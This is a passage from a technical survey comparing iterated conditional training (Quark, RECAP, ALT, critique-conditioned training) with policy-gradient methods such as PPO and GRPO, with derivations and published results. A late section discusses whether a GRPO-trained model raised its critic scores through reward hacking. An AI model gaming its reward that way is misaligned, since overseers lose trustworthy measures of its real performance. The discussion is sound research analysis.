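A small example with labels shows how this can happen. Suppose A gets the label $c_1$ 90% of the time and B gets it 30% of the time. The label $c_2$ occurs once in a billion samples, and all other samples get a third label. The original model writes A and B equally often, and the trainer requests $c_1$ and $c_2$ equally often.

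After the first round, the model writes A 75% of the time under $c_1$. If the rare label $c_2$ only ever follows A, an exact fit makes the model always write A under $c_2$. If it only follows B, the model always writes B. Half of the next pool comes from requests for $c_2$, so A's share of the pool is 87.5% in the first case and 37.5% in the second. After round 2, requests for $c_1$ succeed 87% of the time in the first case and 69% in the second. If $c_2$ never occurs and the model defaults to writing A and B equally often under it, they succeed 80% of the time.

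The problem requires both unreliable labels and a rare event. If A always earned $c_1$ and B never did, apart from the billionth sample, requests for $c_1$ would produce A whatever the pool contained. The policy can still jump near a deterministic environment, but the jump only redistributes probability among equally good actions. With realistic amounts of data, the rare label would never appear, and the result would depend on how the network handles a token with no examples. A trainer can avoid this by requesting only tokens that have many examples.

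Štrupl and colleagues also analyse a regularised loop that mixes each new policy with the uniform distribution over actions, much as online decision transformers keep their policies random. They prove that this version is stable near deterministic environments in the limit of infinitely many rounds, without requiring the two special conditions.

Stability does not guarantee good performance. In the counterexample with $\kappa = 0.6$, mixing in 10% uniform choices lowers success further, from 52% to 51.8%, because the averaged policy is already uniform. For a language model, uniform choices would mean random tokens from the whole vocabulary. Mixing in $p_0$, as Quark's penalty does, is more practical, but the theorem concerns the uniform distribution.

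### Labelling by advantage

When Schmidhuber proposed upside-down reinforcement learning, he limited this kind of loop to deterministic environments and suggested using expected returns in others. Advantage labels apply a similar idea by comparing an action's expected return with the average. In the example with R and S, an even pool has a mean score of 0.55, so R's advantage is −0.05 and S's is +0.05. If actions with a positive advantage get the label $c^+$, one round removes R.

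These labels also speed up the loop when the scorer is noisy. In the running example with U, V and W, let the return be the chance of approval. The average under $p_0$ is 0.153, so V and W have positive advantages and U does not. After one round the model writes V 90% of the time and W 10%, which raises the average to 0.63. V's chance of approval, 0.6, is now below average, and after the second round only W remains. With ordinary fixed labels, W needed 17 rounds to reach 99%.

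Keeping old data slows this down. In a growing pool of equal batches, the original samples of U lower the average, and V stays above it until round 16. The drawback of faster selection is that if the scorer overrates W, the loop reaches that mistake after two rounds.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, used advantage labels to train a robot-control model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. Their method, RECAP, first trains a value function, a network that predicts the average return from the current situation. Each step of an episode gets a reward of −1, except the last, which gets 0 if the episode succeeds and a large negative number if it fails. The predicted value in a successful episode is therefore minus the number of steps remaining. They divide the range of returns into 201 bins and train the network to predict which bin the observed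 return falls into.

For an action $a_i$ at step $i$, with rewards $r$ and predicted values $V$, the estimated advantage is

$$\hat A_i = \sum_{j=i}^{i+N-1} r_j + V(s_{i+N}) - V(s_i)$$

An action's advantage is the total reward over the next $N$ steps, plus the value predicted after them, minus the value predicted at the start. If the robot drops a shirt halfway through folding it, the predicted value falls then, and the actions around the mistake get low advantages. A single label for the whole episode would give the mistake and the good actions before it the same label.

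The trainer adds the text "Advantage: positive" to the model's input if the estimate exceeds a threshold for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. Amin and colleagues set the threshold at the 30th percentile of the value function's predictions for the task. They preferred to adjust this threshold rather than use strong guidance, which can push movements to extremes. Corrections by human operators always count as positive.

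This estimate removes only the luck after step $i+N$, which the value function averages over. It still includes chance events between steps $i$ and $i+N$. If R and S ended the episode within $N$ steps, the estimate would be a single noisy score minus 0.55. With a threshold of zero, R would get the positive label 43% of the time and S 84%, so the loop would still favour S. With a threshold of 0.1, the figures would be 31% and 16%, and the loop would favour R.

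A network that accurately learned the Q-value of each action would avoid this. Amin and colleagues accept that their estimator is less than optimal in principle, but found it simple and highly reliable. If a language-model agent's environment allows restarts, a trainer could instead restart it several times from the same point, take the same action each time and average the results.

### Repeated practice on real robots

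RECAP starts with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many tasks and robots. The trainer then fine-tunes the model on demonstrations of one task, labelling every action positive, and lets the robot practise. After each round of practice, the trainer adds the new data to the earlier data, updates the value function and recomputes the labels, so the same action can be positive in one round and negative in a later one. Unlike Quark, RECAP restarts both the model and the value function from their pretrained weights in every round. Amin and colleagues found that this helped avoid drift.

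The method was tested on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. After practice, the model's throughput (successful completions per hour) more than doubled for espresso and for a varied set of laundry, and its failure rate on these tasks fell by about half. The final model succeeded about 90% of the time or more on everything except the varied laundry.

The gains varied from round to round. On T-shirts and shorts, with 300 unaided attempts per round, the success rate passed 90% after one round, and throughput was up by 50% after two. Box assembly used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with human corrections per round. Its throughput fell after the first round, then reached twice the starting level after the second.

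Two other training methods did worse on the same T-shirt data. Advantage-weighted regression reached a reasonable success rate, but the robot worked more slowly. A variant of PPO was stable only when the trainer kept each update very small, and it struggled to improve on the starting model. Amin and colleagues think both methods had a slight advantage, because they could learn from data that better policies had collected during RECAP. But PPO is designed to learn from its own current samples, so this comparison doesn't show how PPO would perform if it collected its own data.

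In another test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position from which the earlier model often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without human corrections, it succeeded 97% of the time.

These experiments show that a loop with advantage labels can work on long physical tasks, but they don't isolate the benefit of removing luck. None of the comparison models received a label for the whole episode's outcome. Training a model on the same attempts, with "successful episode" in place of "positive advantage", would show how much the value function contributes.

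## How the updates differ from on-policy reinforcement learning

Iterated conditional training and on-policy reinforcement learning take their first gradient step on a newly sampled batch in the same direction. Their updates differ once the trainer takes a second step on the same samples.

### The shared first step

Let $p_\theta(y)$ be the probability of output $y$ under $c^+$ when the model's weights are $\theta$, and suppose that this model has just written the pool. A sample $y$ earns the best label with probability $L(y)$. The expected gradient of the log-likelihood of the $c^+$ examples, per sample in the pool, is therefore

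$$\sum_y p_\theta(y)\, L(y)\, \nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y) = \sum_y L(y)\, \nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(y) = \nabla_\theta \sum_y p_\theta(y)\, L(y)$$

The first equality holds because $\nabla \ln p = \nabla p / p$, and the second because the scorer does not depend on the weights. The right side is the gradient of expected approval, which is the policy gradient with reward $L(y)$. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) writes the policy gradient for pass-or-fail rewards in the same form. *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025) uses a similar argument to present fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers as an approximate policy gradient.

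The original model generates the first pool without a conditioning token, so in round 1 the identity holds only if adding $c^+$ to the input does not yet change the model's output distribution. The formula also omits the effect of training on examples with other conditioning tokens, which changes the shared weights.

After one step, the samples come from a slightly outdated model. A policy-gradient method would draw new ones, while the loop goes on fitting the old ones. This is still safe under exact fit. Write $p^+$ for the distribution of the $c^+$ examples, which is $\mu_t L / Z_t$. Because the log of an average is at least the average of the logs,

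$$\ln \sum_y p_\theta(y) L(y) \;\ge\; \ln Z_t + \sum_y p^+(y) \ln \frac{p_\theta(y)}{\mu_t(y)}$$

The right side is the average log-likelihood of the $c^+$ examples plus a constant. The two sides are equal when $p_\theta = \mu_t$, so further training on the old samples raises a lower bound on approval. When the fit is exact, approval is at least $Z_t\, e^{\mathrm{KL}(p^+ \| \mu_t)}$. In the first round of the running example with U, V and W, this bound is 0.214, and approval rises from 0.153 to 0.324. Eysenbach and colleagues classify the loop as an expectation-maximisation method of policy search, because such methods alternate between reweighting samples and fitting them.

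### Training to convergence as mirror descent

An ordinary gradient step limits how far the weights move. The natural policy gradient instead limits how far the distribution moves. It takes a simple form for a tabular softmax policy, which stores one adjustable number, a logit, for every action in every state and makes each probability proportional to $e^{\text{logit}}$. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that the update then multiplies the old probabilities by exponential weights. In the notation of *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026), it is

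$$\pi_{t+1}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi_t(a \mid s)\, \exp\big(\eta\, Q^{\pi_t}(s,a)\big)}{Z_t(s)}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. If the action is a whole output, the Q-value is just its reward. Setting the reward to $\ln L(y)$ and $\eta$ to 1 turns the exponential into $L(y)$, and the update becomes $p_{t+1} \propto p_t L$. One exact round with fixed labels and a fresh pool is therefore one step of natural policy gradient.

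*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) identifies the same update as mirror descent. Each step maximises expected reward minus $1/\eta$ times the KL divergence from the current policy. With $\eta = 1$ and reward $\ln L$, this is the objective $J$ from the analysis of fixed labels. The paper also proves that natural policy gradient converges exponentially fast when the gradients are exact, which is consistent with the loop's geometric convergence.

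The logarithm affects the order in which outputs disappear. With reward $L$ and a step size of 1, V's odds against U would grow by a factor of $e^{0.5} = 1.65$ per step, and W's odds against V by $e^{0.3} = 1.35$. The loop's factors are 6 and 1.5, so it removes poor outputs much faster than it separates good ones. An output with $L = 0$ has a reward of $\log L = -\infty$ and vanishes in one exact round, whereas natural policy gradient with reward $L$ cannot completely remove any output in a finite number of steps.

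### A fixed target and a moving one

The optimum of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is proportional to $p_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\alpha}$. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that this optimum is unique and gives every action positive probability if the original policy does. Longer training brings the model closer to this distribution, where further updates leave it unchanged. Each round of the unpenalised loop instead produces a new distribution of this form, with reward $\ln L$ and $\alpha = 1/t$ after $t$ rounds.

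The fixed target has its own drawback. *SAGE* (2026) points out that an update that multiplies $p_0$ leaves outputs suppressed where $p_0$ has low density, so a good but unusual solution may stay rare. The loop has the same limitation in its early rounds.

Many recent runs have no fixed target of this kind because they omit the penalty. They often use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several responses to each prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from its reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Lochab and colleagues set the KL weight to zero, as does Chaudhry (2026) in *Is it RL or Data?* *RL in Name Only?* (2025) drops the penalty from its analysis on the grounds that GRPO's clipping already keeps each new policy near the previous one. But the previous policy also changes during training, so clipping limits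 the size of each update, as each round of the loop does, and the length of training again determines how far the model gets from $p_0$.

Even with a penalty, GRPO's target shifts during training because the standard deviation depends on the current success rate. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works this out for pass-or-fail rewards, assuming that each iteration reaches its optimum and that there is no clipping. If $s_t$ is the success rate after iteration $t$, then apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero,

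$$\frac{s_{t+1}}{1 - s_{t+1}} = \frac{s_0}{1 - s_0}\, \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\alpha \sqrt{s_t (1 - s_t)}}\right)$$

For $s_0 = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the success rate jumps from 10% to 76%, falls to 53%, and settles at 45%. Without the division by the standard deviation, the optimum would be 23%. Halving $\alpha$ raises the success rate to 99% after one iteration and practically 100% after two. Mroueh proves that every fixed point is above the original success rate, but there can be several, and the iteration may not converge to any of them. In a run with a small Qwen model on school mathematics problems, the success rate quickly reached 100% on some prompts and oscillated on others.

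### How each method treats equally good outputs

Natural policy gradient and the optimum with a KL penalty both keep the ratio of equally good outputs, as the exact loop does. Plain policy gradient on logits does not. For a softmax table with logits $\theta_y$, the gradient of approval is

$$\frac{\partial Z}{\partial \theta_y} = p(y)\,\big(L(y) - Z\big)$$

If outputs A and B have the same $L$, each small step of size $\eta$ changes the log of their probability ratio by $\eta\,(p(A) - p(B))(L - Z)$. This change is positive whenever A is more likely than B and approval $Z$ is still below $L$, so A gains on B only because it is already more common.

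Suppose outputs A and B are always accepted and a third output, C, never is. The original model writes A 20% of the time, B 10% and C 70%. One exact round of the loop gives 67% A and 33% B. Under policy gradient with very small steps, the sum of the logits and the quantity $e^{-\theta_A} - e^{-\theta_B}$ both stay constant, where $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the logits of A and B. These two constraints determine the path.

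| Approval | A to B in the loop | A to B under plain policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (start) | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 90% | – | 5 to 1 |
| 99% | – | 14 to 1 |
| 100% | 2 to 1 | Grows without limit as approval nears 100% |

The drift occurs only if the model sometimes writes C. If it wrote only A and B, approval would already be at its maximum and the gradient would be zero. Lochab and colleagues prove that any distribution over correct outputs is a stationary point of the pass-or-fail objective, so the objective does not depend on their proportions. They derive the same kind of drift for GRPO. In the example, dividing by the standard deviation changes how fast the model moves along its path but does not change the path.

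Random sampling makes the imbalance worse. In a controlled experiment with three correct outputs, Lochab and colleagues found that GRPO concentrated on whichever one the model preferred at the start. When all three started out equally likely, it concentrated on the one that happened to be sampled most in the early batches. Penalising unequal shares among correct solutions raised the average chance of solving a mathematics problem within 64 attempts by 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points in three models. This supports their explanation, although the penalty would also even out proportions that the original model had for good reason.

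Correct outputs can gain different amounts of probability while the ratio between them stays the same. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves that a correct output's gain in probability is proportional to its original probability, and treats this as a cause of lost diversity. The exact loop has the same property, but in the example, A gains 47 percentage points and B gains 23, and their ratio stays at 2 to 1.

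The loop's advantage also depends on how well it fits each pool. The first gradient step on a pool is a policy-gradient step and favours A in the same way, so a loop that takes only one step per round is plain policy gradient. Further steps on the same pool restore the 2 to 1 ratio, because that is the ratio in the data. A trainer who stops each round early and draws a new pool repeats the biased early steps without the later ones that correct them.

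### What the trainer does with failures

In the loop, a sample with a poor label affects outputs under $c^+$ only through the weights the tokens share. Reinforcement learning usually subtracts a baseline, such as the average reward, so a failure counts negatively and training directly lowers its probability.

The baseline $b$ does not change the expected step, because $\sum_y p_\theta(y)\, b\, \nabla_\theta \ln p_\theta(y) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$, but it does change the step computed from a small batch. If one response in a group of eight passes, GRPO gives it an advantage of $\sqrt{7} \approx 2.65$ and each failure $-0.38$. These advantages sum to zero, so in a softmax table, outputs missing from the batch keep their logits. With rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline, the success would lower the logits of every missing output, including good ones.

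Under simplifying assumptions, *RL in Name Only?* reduces GRPO with pass-or-fail rewards to supervised learning that gives correct responses positive weights and incorrect responses negative weights. Repeated training on the same negatively weighted failures may have no optimum, because their log-probability can fall without limit. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) associates negative examples with catastrophic failure of the model and notes that removing them makes the objective bounded above. Quality tokens let the loop keep failures in the training set without this problem, because every example has a positive weight under its own token.

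Researchers still dispute how much a model gains from training on its failures. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) attributes GRPO's main benefit to skipping prompts on which all responses pass or all fail. Chaudhry fine-tuned a model on its successes on prompts filtered in much the same way, but GRPO still did better.

GRPO also weights prompts differently than the loop does. Mroueh's formula for the advantage gives the successes on a prompt with success rate $s$ a combined weight of $s\sqrt{(1-s)/s} = \sqrt{s(1-s)}$. This weight is 0.3 both for a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time and for one that it solves 90% of the time. In the loop, the easier prompt supplies nine times as many $c^+$ examples.

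### Old samples and where they came from

To estimate a policy gradient from another model's samples, the trainer has to multiply each sample's contribution by an importance weight, the ratio of the sample's probability under the current model to its probability under the source model. This ratio varies widely for long texts. If the current model makes each of 100 tokens 5% more likely than the source did, the weight is $1.05^{100}$, or about 131. Eysenbach and colleagues warn that weights for whole trajectories typically have high variance.

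PPO and GRPO reuse samples only while the model is close to the one that generated them. For a sample with a positive advantage, their objective stops rewarding increases in its probability once the ratio of its current probability to its probability when sampled exceeds $1 + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the limit is a 20% increase, whereas the first exact round of the loop multiplies W's probability by 5.9. A trainer can also draw new samples for every step. Chaudhry's GRPO runs did this 300 times, compared with three rounds for the iterated version of fine-tuning on successes.

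The loop can train on any correctly labelled sample without an importance weight, but the distribution the samples come from then becomes the prior. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* makes this explicit for fine-tuning with positive rewards, where the training target is the source distribution multiplied by the reward and does not depend on the current model.

In the first example, A earns the best label 90% of the time and B 30%. If the current model writes A half the time, but the pool comes from a weaker model that writes A only 10% of the time, the $c^+$ examples are 25% A. An exact fit to them lowers the current model's share of A from 50% to 25%, and its approval from 0.60 to 0.45. With importance weights of 5 for A and 0.56 for B, the same samples would raise A's share to 75% and approval to 0.75. The weights are needed because relabelled old data is still unrepresentative of the current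 model, even though every output carries the label it earned.

Quantile labels reduce this problem in a growing pool, since few old samples keep the best token. The problem remains when an outside source supplies many high-scoring outputs in a style the original model would rarely use.

### When the model cannot represent the target

Even when the loop and reinforcement learning share a target, they minimise different divergences, which matters if the model is too limited to represent that target. The loop minimises the forward divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{target} \,\|\, \text{model})$, which is large if the model misses outputs the target contains. Reinforcement learning minimises the reverse divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(\text{model} \,\|\, \text{target})$, which is large if the model produces outputs the target excludes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, calls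 fitting with the forward divergence mode covering and fitting with the reverse divergence mode seeking, where a mode is a cluster of likely outputs.

For example, suppose that an output has two tokens, each *a* or *b*, and that the scorer accepts only *aa* and *bb*. The model must choose the two tokens independently, and at first it chooses each letter half the time. After one round, the target is half *aa* and half *bb*. The best forward fit matches the frequency of each letter, so the model is unchanged and still writes *ab* or *ba* half the time. The reverse divergence is infinite for any model that ever writes *ab* or *ba*, so the best reverse fit either always writes *aa* or always writes *bb*, which makes every output acceptable but loses one of the two acceptable answers.

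A penalty toward $p_0$ softens this outcome only if it is strong. With a reward of 1 for accepted outputs, the best independent model stays at 50–50 when the penalty weight $\alpha$ is at least 0.5. At $\alpha = 0.1$ it produces a single pair more than 99.9% of the time. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts this behaviour whenever the network cannot represent the original model restricted to valid outputs. A small penalty weight then pushes training toward a few valid outputs, even though the penalty is meant to preserve the original model.

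*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes forward divergence as the natural remedy but impractical, because it requires samples from the target. The loop can obtain such samples because each round's target is close to the current distribution. An output from the current pool that earns the best label is a draw from that target, $\mu_t L / Z_t$. In the running example, a trainer who wanted to draw directly from the round-10 distribution would need outputs of $p_0$ that passed ten independent ratings, and only one in 248 would pass.

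A model that covers every mode within each round can still lose modes over many rounds. In the two-token example, suppose the original model chooses *a* 51% of the time at each position. Among the accepted outputs, the odds of *a* are the square of its odds in the pool. The refitted model applies these new odds to both tokens, so the odds are squared again in every round. After seven rounds the model chooses *a* 99.4% of the time and almost never produces *bb*, whereas an exact fit would have kept the odds of *aa* to *bb* at 1.08 to 1. A limited model trained in this loop can therefore fail to improve at first and later collapse onto one mode.

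Forward divergence also does not guarantee that the model keeps its other abilities. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that fitting a new target can pull probability away from old behaviour, while reinforcement learning can shift one part of the distribution and leave the rest unchanged. If the $c^+$ examples cover only a narrow task, mode covering applies only to that task, and the likelihood does not reward retaining anything else.

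### The methods side by side

The table assumes single outputs, fixed labels, a fresh pool and exact updates. $Z$ is the current approval rate. The rows for GRPO and Quark's penalty use the simplified versions analysed above and in the section on holding the loop near $p_0$.

| Method | Update | Where it settles from $p_0$ | What restrains it | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, no penalty | $p_{t+1} \propto p_t L$ | $p_0$ restricted to the top-rated outputs | The number of rounds | Train other tokens |
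| Loop with Quark's penalty, one-token outputs | $p_{t+1} = \dfrac{p_t L/Z + \beta p_0}{1+\beta}$ | $\dfrac{\beta p_0}{1+\beta-L/Z}$, with $Z$ at its final value | $\beta$ | Train other tokens |
| Plain policy gradient, softmax table | Logit of $y$ rises by $\eta\, p(y)(L(y)-Z)$ | Top-rated outputs, with the likeliest favoured | Step size and number of steps | Pushed down directly if there is a baseline |
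| Natural policy gradient | $p_{t+1} \propto p_t\, e^{\eta r}$ | $p_0$ restricted to the top-rated outputs | Step size and number of steps | Lose share according to their reward |
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty | Gradient steps toward one optimum | $p_0\, e^{r/\alpha}$, rescaled | $\alpha$ | Pushed down directly if there is a baseline |
| GRPO with a KL penalty, pass-or-fail reward, no clipping | $p_0$'s odds of success times $e^{1/(\alpha\sqrt{s_t(1-s_t)})}$ | A success rate above $p_0$'s, if it converges | $\alpha$ | Negative advantage, larger when failures are rare |

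## Measured comparisons with reinforcement learning

In published experiments that compare the two directly, conditional training has mostly matched or beaten reinforcement learning. The margins are often small, and in every case the researchers who developed the conditional method also ran or chose the reinforcement learning baseline.

### Quark and PPO on GPT-2

Lu and colleagues compared Quark with their own implementation of PPO, which also had a KL penalty. In the toxicity task, they sampled 25 continuations of each prompt and counted how often at least one was toxic. They used held-out prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and, as an out-of-domain test, prompts for creative writing. In the sentiment task, they trained models to write positive text after negative prompts, or the reverse.

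| Measure | GPT-2 | PPO | Quark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts with a toxic continuation, in domain | 52.0% | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| Prompts with a toxic continuation, out of domain | 61.0% | 4.8% | 1.8% |
| Perplexity, in domain | 11.31 | 14.27 | 12.47 |
| Perplexity, out of domain | 12.99 | 15.49 | 14.49 |
| Positive continuations of negative prompts (higher is better) | 0.0% | 43.1% | 46.6% |
| Positive continuations of positive prompts (lower is better) | 99.1% | 32.2% | 27.5% |

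Quark and PPO both removed more than 90% of the toxic cases, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on which one the trainer uses. Quark's lead over PPO is 0.9 percentage points in domain and 3 points out of domain. With 10,000 in-domain test prompts, the choice of prompts alone would rarely produce a gap of 0.9 points. But results also vary between training runs, and Lu and colleagues had too few runs to measure that variation. Their ablations give a rough idea of it. If the earlier reading of their code is right, the run without a KL term and the run with the approximate one should be practically the same method, yet they differ by 0.7 points. The in-domain lead could therefore be chance, but the out-of-domain lead is less likely to be.

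Human ratings provide a check that doesn't depend on the scorer used in training. Lu and colleagues write that raters found Quark's text less toxic than every baseline's, but their figures show a tie with PPO in domain, where raters judged each model's text less toxic in 12% of comparisons. On the out-of-domain writing prompts, raters judged Quark less toxic in 15% of comparisons and PPO in 8%. They also found Quark more fluent than PPO, by 28% to 18% in domain and 32% to 20% out of domain. The fluency ratings agree with the perplexities, so the evidence that Quark writes more fluent text than PPO is stronger than the evidence that it writes less toxic text.

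Lu and colleagues searched over the number of quantiles, the penalty weight and the frequency of exploration for Quark. They describe no such search for PPO, which is known to be sensitive to its settings. A better-tuned PPO might have closed gaps of this size.

### A baseline that hardly learned

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) report a much larger gap in *The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers*. Their method, hindsight instruction relabelling, samples answers, checks them, and rewrites each instruction to fit the answer the model gave. They trained FLAN-T5-large, a language model already tuned to follow instructions, on twelve reasoning tasks from the BigBench benchmark. One baseline, PPO, received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Another, final-answer RL, imitated only the correct answers.

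The untrained model averaged 26.8% over the twelve tasks, PPO 34.7%, final-answer RL 56.2% and hindsight relabelling 67.7%. On eight of the tasks, PPO scored less than four points above the untrained model or below it. Zhang and colleagues used a public implementation of PPO and report searching extensively for good settings, but found its performance unsatisfactory.

In theory, imitating correct answers and following the policy gradient with a pass-or-fail reward initially change the model in the same direction, so a working PPO run should make progress where imitation does. But on a task about recognising geometric shapes, imitation raised accuracy from 9.7% to 66.7%, while PPO reached only 11.0%. This gap more likely reflects a problem in the PPO runs, such as a strong penalty or unstable updates, than a general weakness of reinforcement learning.

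Final-answer RL is a more informative baseline because it differs from the loop mainly in discarding failures. But Zhang and colleagues also added several terms to their loss that had large effects, so the comparison doesn't show how much the model gained from relabelled failures. On a task that requires putting three objects in order, the full method scored 91.7% and final-answer RL scored 86.7%. The full method's score fell to 48.3% without a bonus for varied outputs and to 23.3% without label smoothing, which stops the model from becoming too certain of each token.

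### Words in place of tokens

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) introduces ALT, a method that replaces Quark's initially meaningless tokens with words that already have a meaning. For toxicity, ALT keeps Quark's five quantiles but names them, from "very toxic" to "nontoxic". With the same model and prompts, average maximum toxicity fell to 0.082, and 0.4% of prompts produced a toxic continuation.

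Abadal Lloret and colleagues report that ALT reduces average maximum toxicity by 62% compared with PPO, but the two scores come from different versions of Perspective, a scorer that Google updates over time. When they tested Quark's old checkpoint on the newer version, its score fell from 0.196 to 0.148. For PPO, they used the old score of 0.218. The drop in Quark's score is more than twice the original gap between Quark and PPO. If the update had lowered PPO's score in the same proportion, it would be about 0.165, and ALT's reduction would be 50%.

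The comparison between ALT and Quark is also confounded. ALT was trained on ratings from the newer version and Quark on ratings from the older one, and ALT's loss included a bonus for varied outputs. That bonus might explain why Abadal Lloret and colleagues needed the KL penalty to keep the model from writing non-toxic gibberish, whereas removing the penalty from Quark had done little harm.

They also trained GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. All the methods started from a model fine-tuned on human summaries. The baseline was a ready-made PPO checkpoint. GPT-4 judged which of two summaries was better.

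| Model | Reward | Perplexity under the starting model | Average length | Training prompts | Wins against PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.89 | 1.96 | 31 | – | – |
| PPO | 3.38 | 2.29 | 68 | 116,000 | – |
| Quark | 3.52 | 1.82 | 49 | 19,000 | 36% |
| ALT | 3.58 | 2.20 | 46 | 19,000 | 50% |

Quark earned a higher reward than PPO but lost most of the comparisons that GPT-4 judged, so which method is better depends on the measure. GPT-4 tends to favour longer responses, and PPO's summaries were the longest. Length can't fully explain Quark's losses, though, because ALT's summaries were shorter than Quark's and still did about as well as PPO's.

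Abadal Lloret and colleagues say that ALT needed only about 20% of PPO's training samples, but this figure counts prompts. Their loop drew 96 summaries for each prompt, or about 1.8 million in total, and the reward model had to score them all before the trainer could pick ten per prompt for training. If scoring takes a lot of compute, the loop may use more compute than PPO. The large groups let them assign quantiles within each prompt, which they found crucial for training. That supports the earlier concern about ranking samples from different prompts together.

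### Written critiques and GRPO

When Abadal Lloret and colleagues let GPT-3.5-Turbo comment freely on each summary, six rounds of training did not improve on the starting model. They suspect the critic was the cause, because it sometimes gave contradictory comments on the same summary. Under the theory, such a critic makes the label likelihood nearly equal for all outputs, so conditioning on praise changes little.

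Luo and colleagues had more success with free-form critiques in September 2025. They started from the base version of the open model Qwen2.5-7B and used GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, as the critic. For mathematics, they used a collection of 251,000 problems.

In the offline stage, the base model writes eight answers to each problem. The trainer drops problems on which all eight are right or all are wrong, then picks one right and one wrong answer to each remaining problem. GPT-5-nano critiques each answer and scores it from 0 to 10. The base model then learns to produce each answer given the problem and the critique. The trainer also uses the scores to collect a pool of positive critiques.

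In the online stage, the trainer puts a positive critique from this pool before each of 2,048 problems and samples four answers per problem. GPT-5-nano critiques the new answers, and the model trains on each answer with the critique GPT-5-nano gave it. After four gradient updates, the trainer samples new answers.

The GRPO baseline learned from GPT-5-nano's numerical scores under the same prompt template. The other baseline was fine-tuning on correct answers only, either alone or followed by GRPO. The averages below cover five mathematics tests and three general reasoning tests.

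| Training | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 27.0% | 38.7% |
| GRPO | 38.4% | 43.9% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 30.4% | 44.6% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers, then GRPO | 37.1% | 47.5% |
| Conditional training, offline stage only | 28.8% | 43.5% |
| Conditional training, both stages | 38.7% | 47.8% |

After the offline stage, the conditional model performs slightly worse than a model trained only on correct answers. Under exact fit, the two should perform equally well if the critic praises all the correct answers and no others. The gap suggests that vague or mistaken critiques reduce performance, as Luo and colleagues also think.

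The online stage brings a large improvement, but the final 0.3-point lead over GRPO in mathematics is too small to be meaningful. Two of the five tests are editions of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), with only 30 problems each. Solving one more of these problems in every test run would raise the overall average by 0.67 points. The lead is also inconsistent across tests. The conditional model scores 25.0% to GRPO's 20.0% on the 2024 AIME, but 7.5% to GRPO's 13.3% on the 2025 edition.

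The training schedule made a larger difference than this gap. The conditional model averaged 35.3% with one gradient update per batch of new answers, 3.4 points lower than with four. The earlier analysis of rounds with a single gradient step predicts an effect in this direction. However, each batch in the four-update run was also four times as large, so part of the gain may come from more data. Critiques written like an ordinary user's, such as "I am confused", lowered the average from 35.3% to 32.8%, still well above the base model.

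Luo and colleagues describe the method as working without a verifier, but in these experiments GPT-5-nano could see the reference answer to each problem, and the offline stage used correctness to select its examples. GRPO usually learns mathematics from automatic checks of the final answer. It might have done better or worse with those checks instead of GPT-5-nano's scores. The comparison shows that the two methods can make similar use of the same critic, but not that critiques can replace checked answers.

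### Does a lower score mean less reward hacking?

During training, GRPO's answers began to receive higher scores from GPT-5-nano than the conditional model's, although the two models were about equally accurate on the mathematics tests. Luo and colleagues take this as a sign that their conditional method avoids reward hacking, where a model raises its score without improving at what the score is supposed to measure.

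GPT-5-nano rated the rigour, completeness and clarity of an answer as well as its correctness, so the model trained with GRPO may instead have scored higher because its solutions were clearer. That would be a real improvement that a test of final answers can't detect. Reward hacking would be more plausible if the GRPO model's accuracy had fallen as its score rose, but Luo and colleagues don't report such a decline.

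The loop would likely score lower than GRPO even with a perfect critic. GRPO keeps favouring the higher-scoring answers in a group as long as the scores differ. The loop conditions only on a positive critique, so once nearly all answers earn one, it does little to favour a 10 over an 8.

To tell these explanations apart, mathematicians could rate the rigour and clarity of both models' correct answers to the same problems, without knowing which model wrote them. If GRPO's answers were no better, its higher scores would look like reward hacking. If they were better, the conditional model would have learned less from the critic.

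### What the requested critique controls

Luo and colleagues also tested whether the model had learned what the critiques mean. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, it solved 68.5% when they requested entirely positive feedback and 17.1% when they requested entirely negative feedback. The base model solved 63.8%. Requesting feedback that mentioned superfluous code raised the share of answers containing code from 23% to 74%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a version of the model tuned to follow instructions, solved between 76% and 78% whichever critique they put in its prompt.

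The model responds to the critiques, but much more strongly to harsh criticism than to praise. Compared with the base model, praise multiplied the odds of a correct answer by only 1.2, while harsh criticism divided them by 8.5. With an exact fit and a critic who knows the right answers, praise would produce only correct answers to any problem that the base model sometimes solves. The gap is probably due to generalisation. The test problems are new to the model, and answering them correctly requires solving them, which is harder than writing a wrong answer on request.

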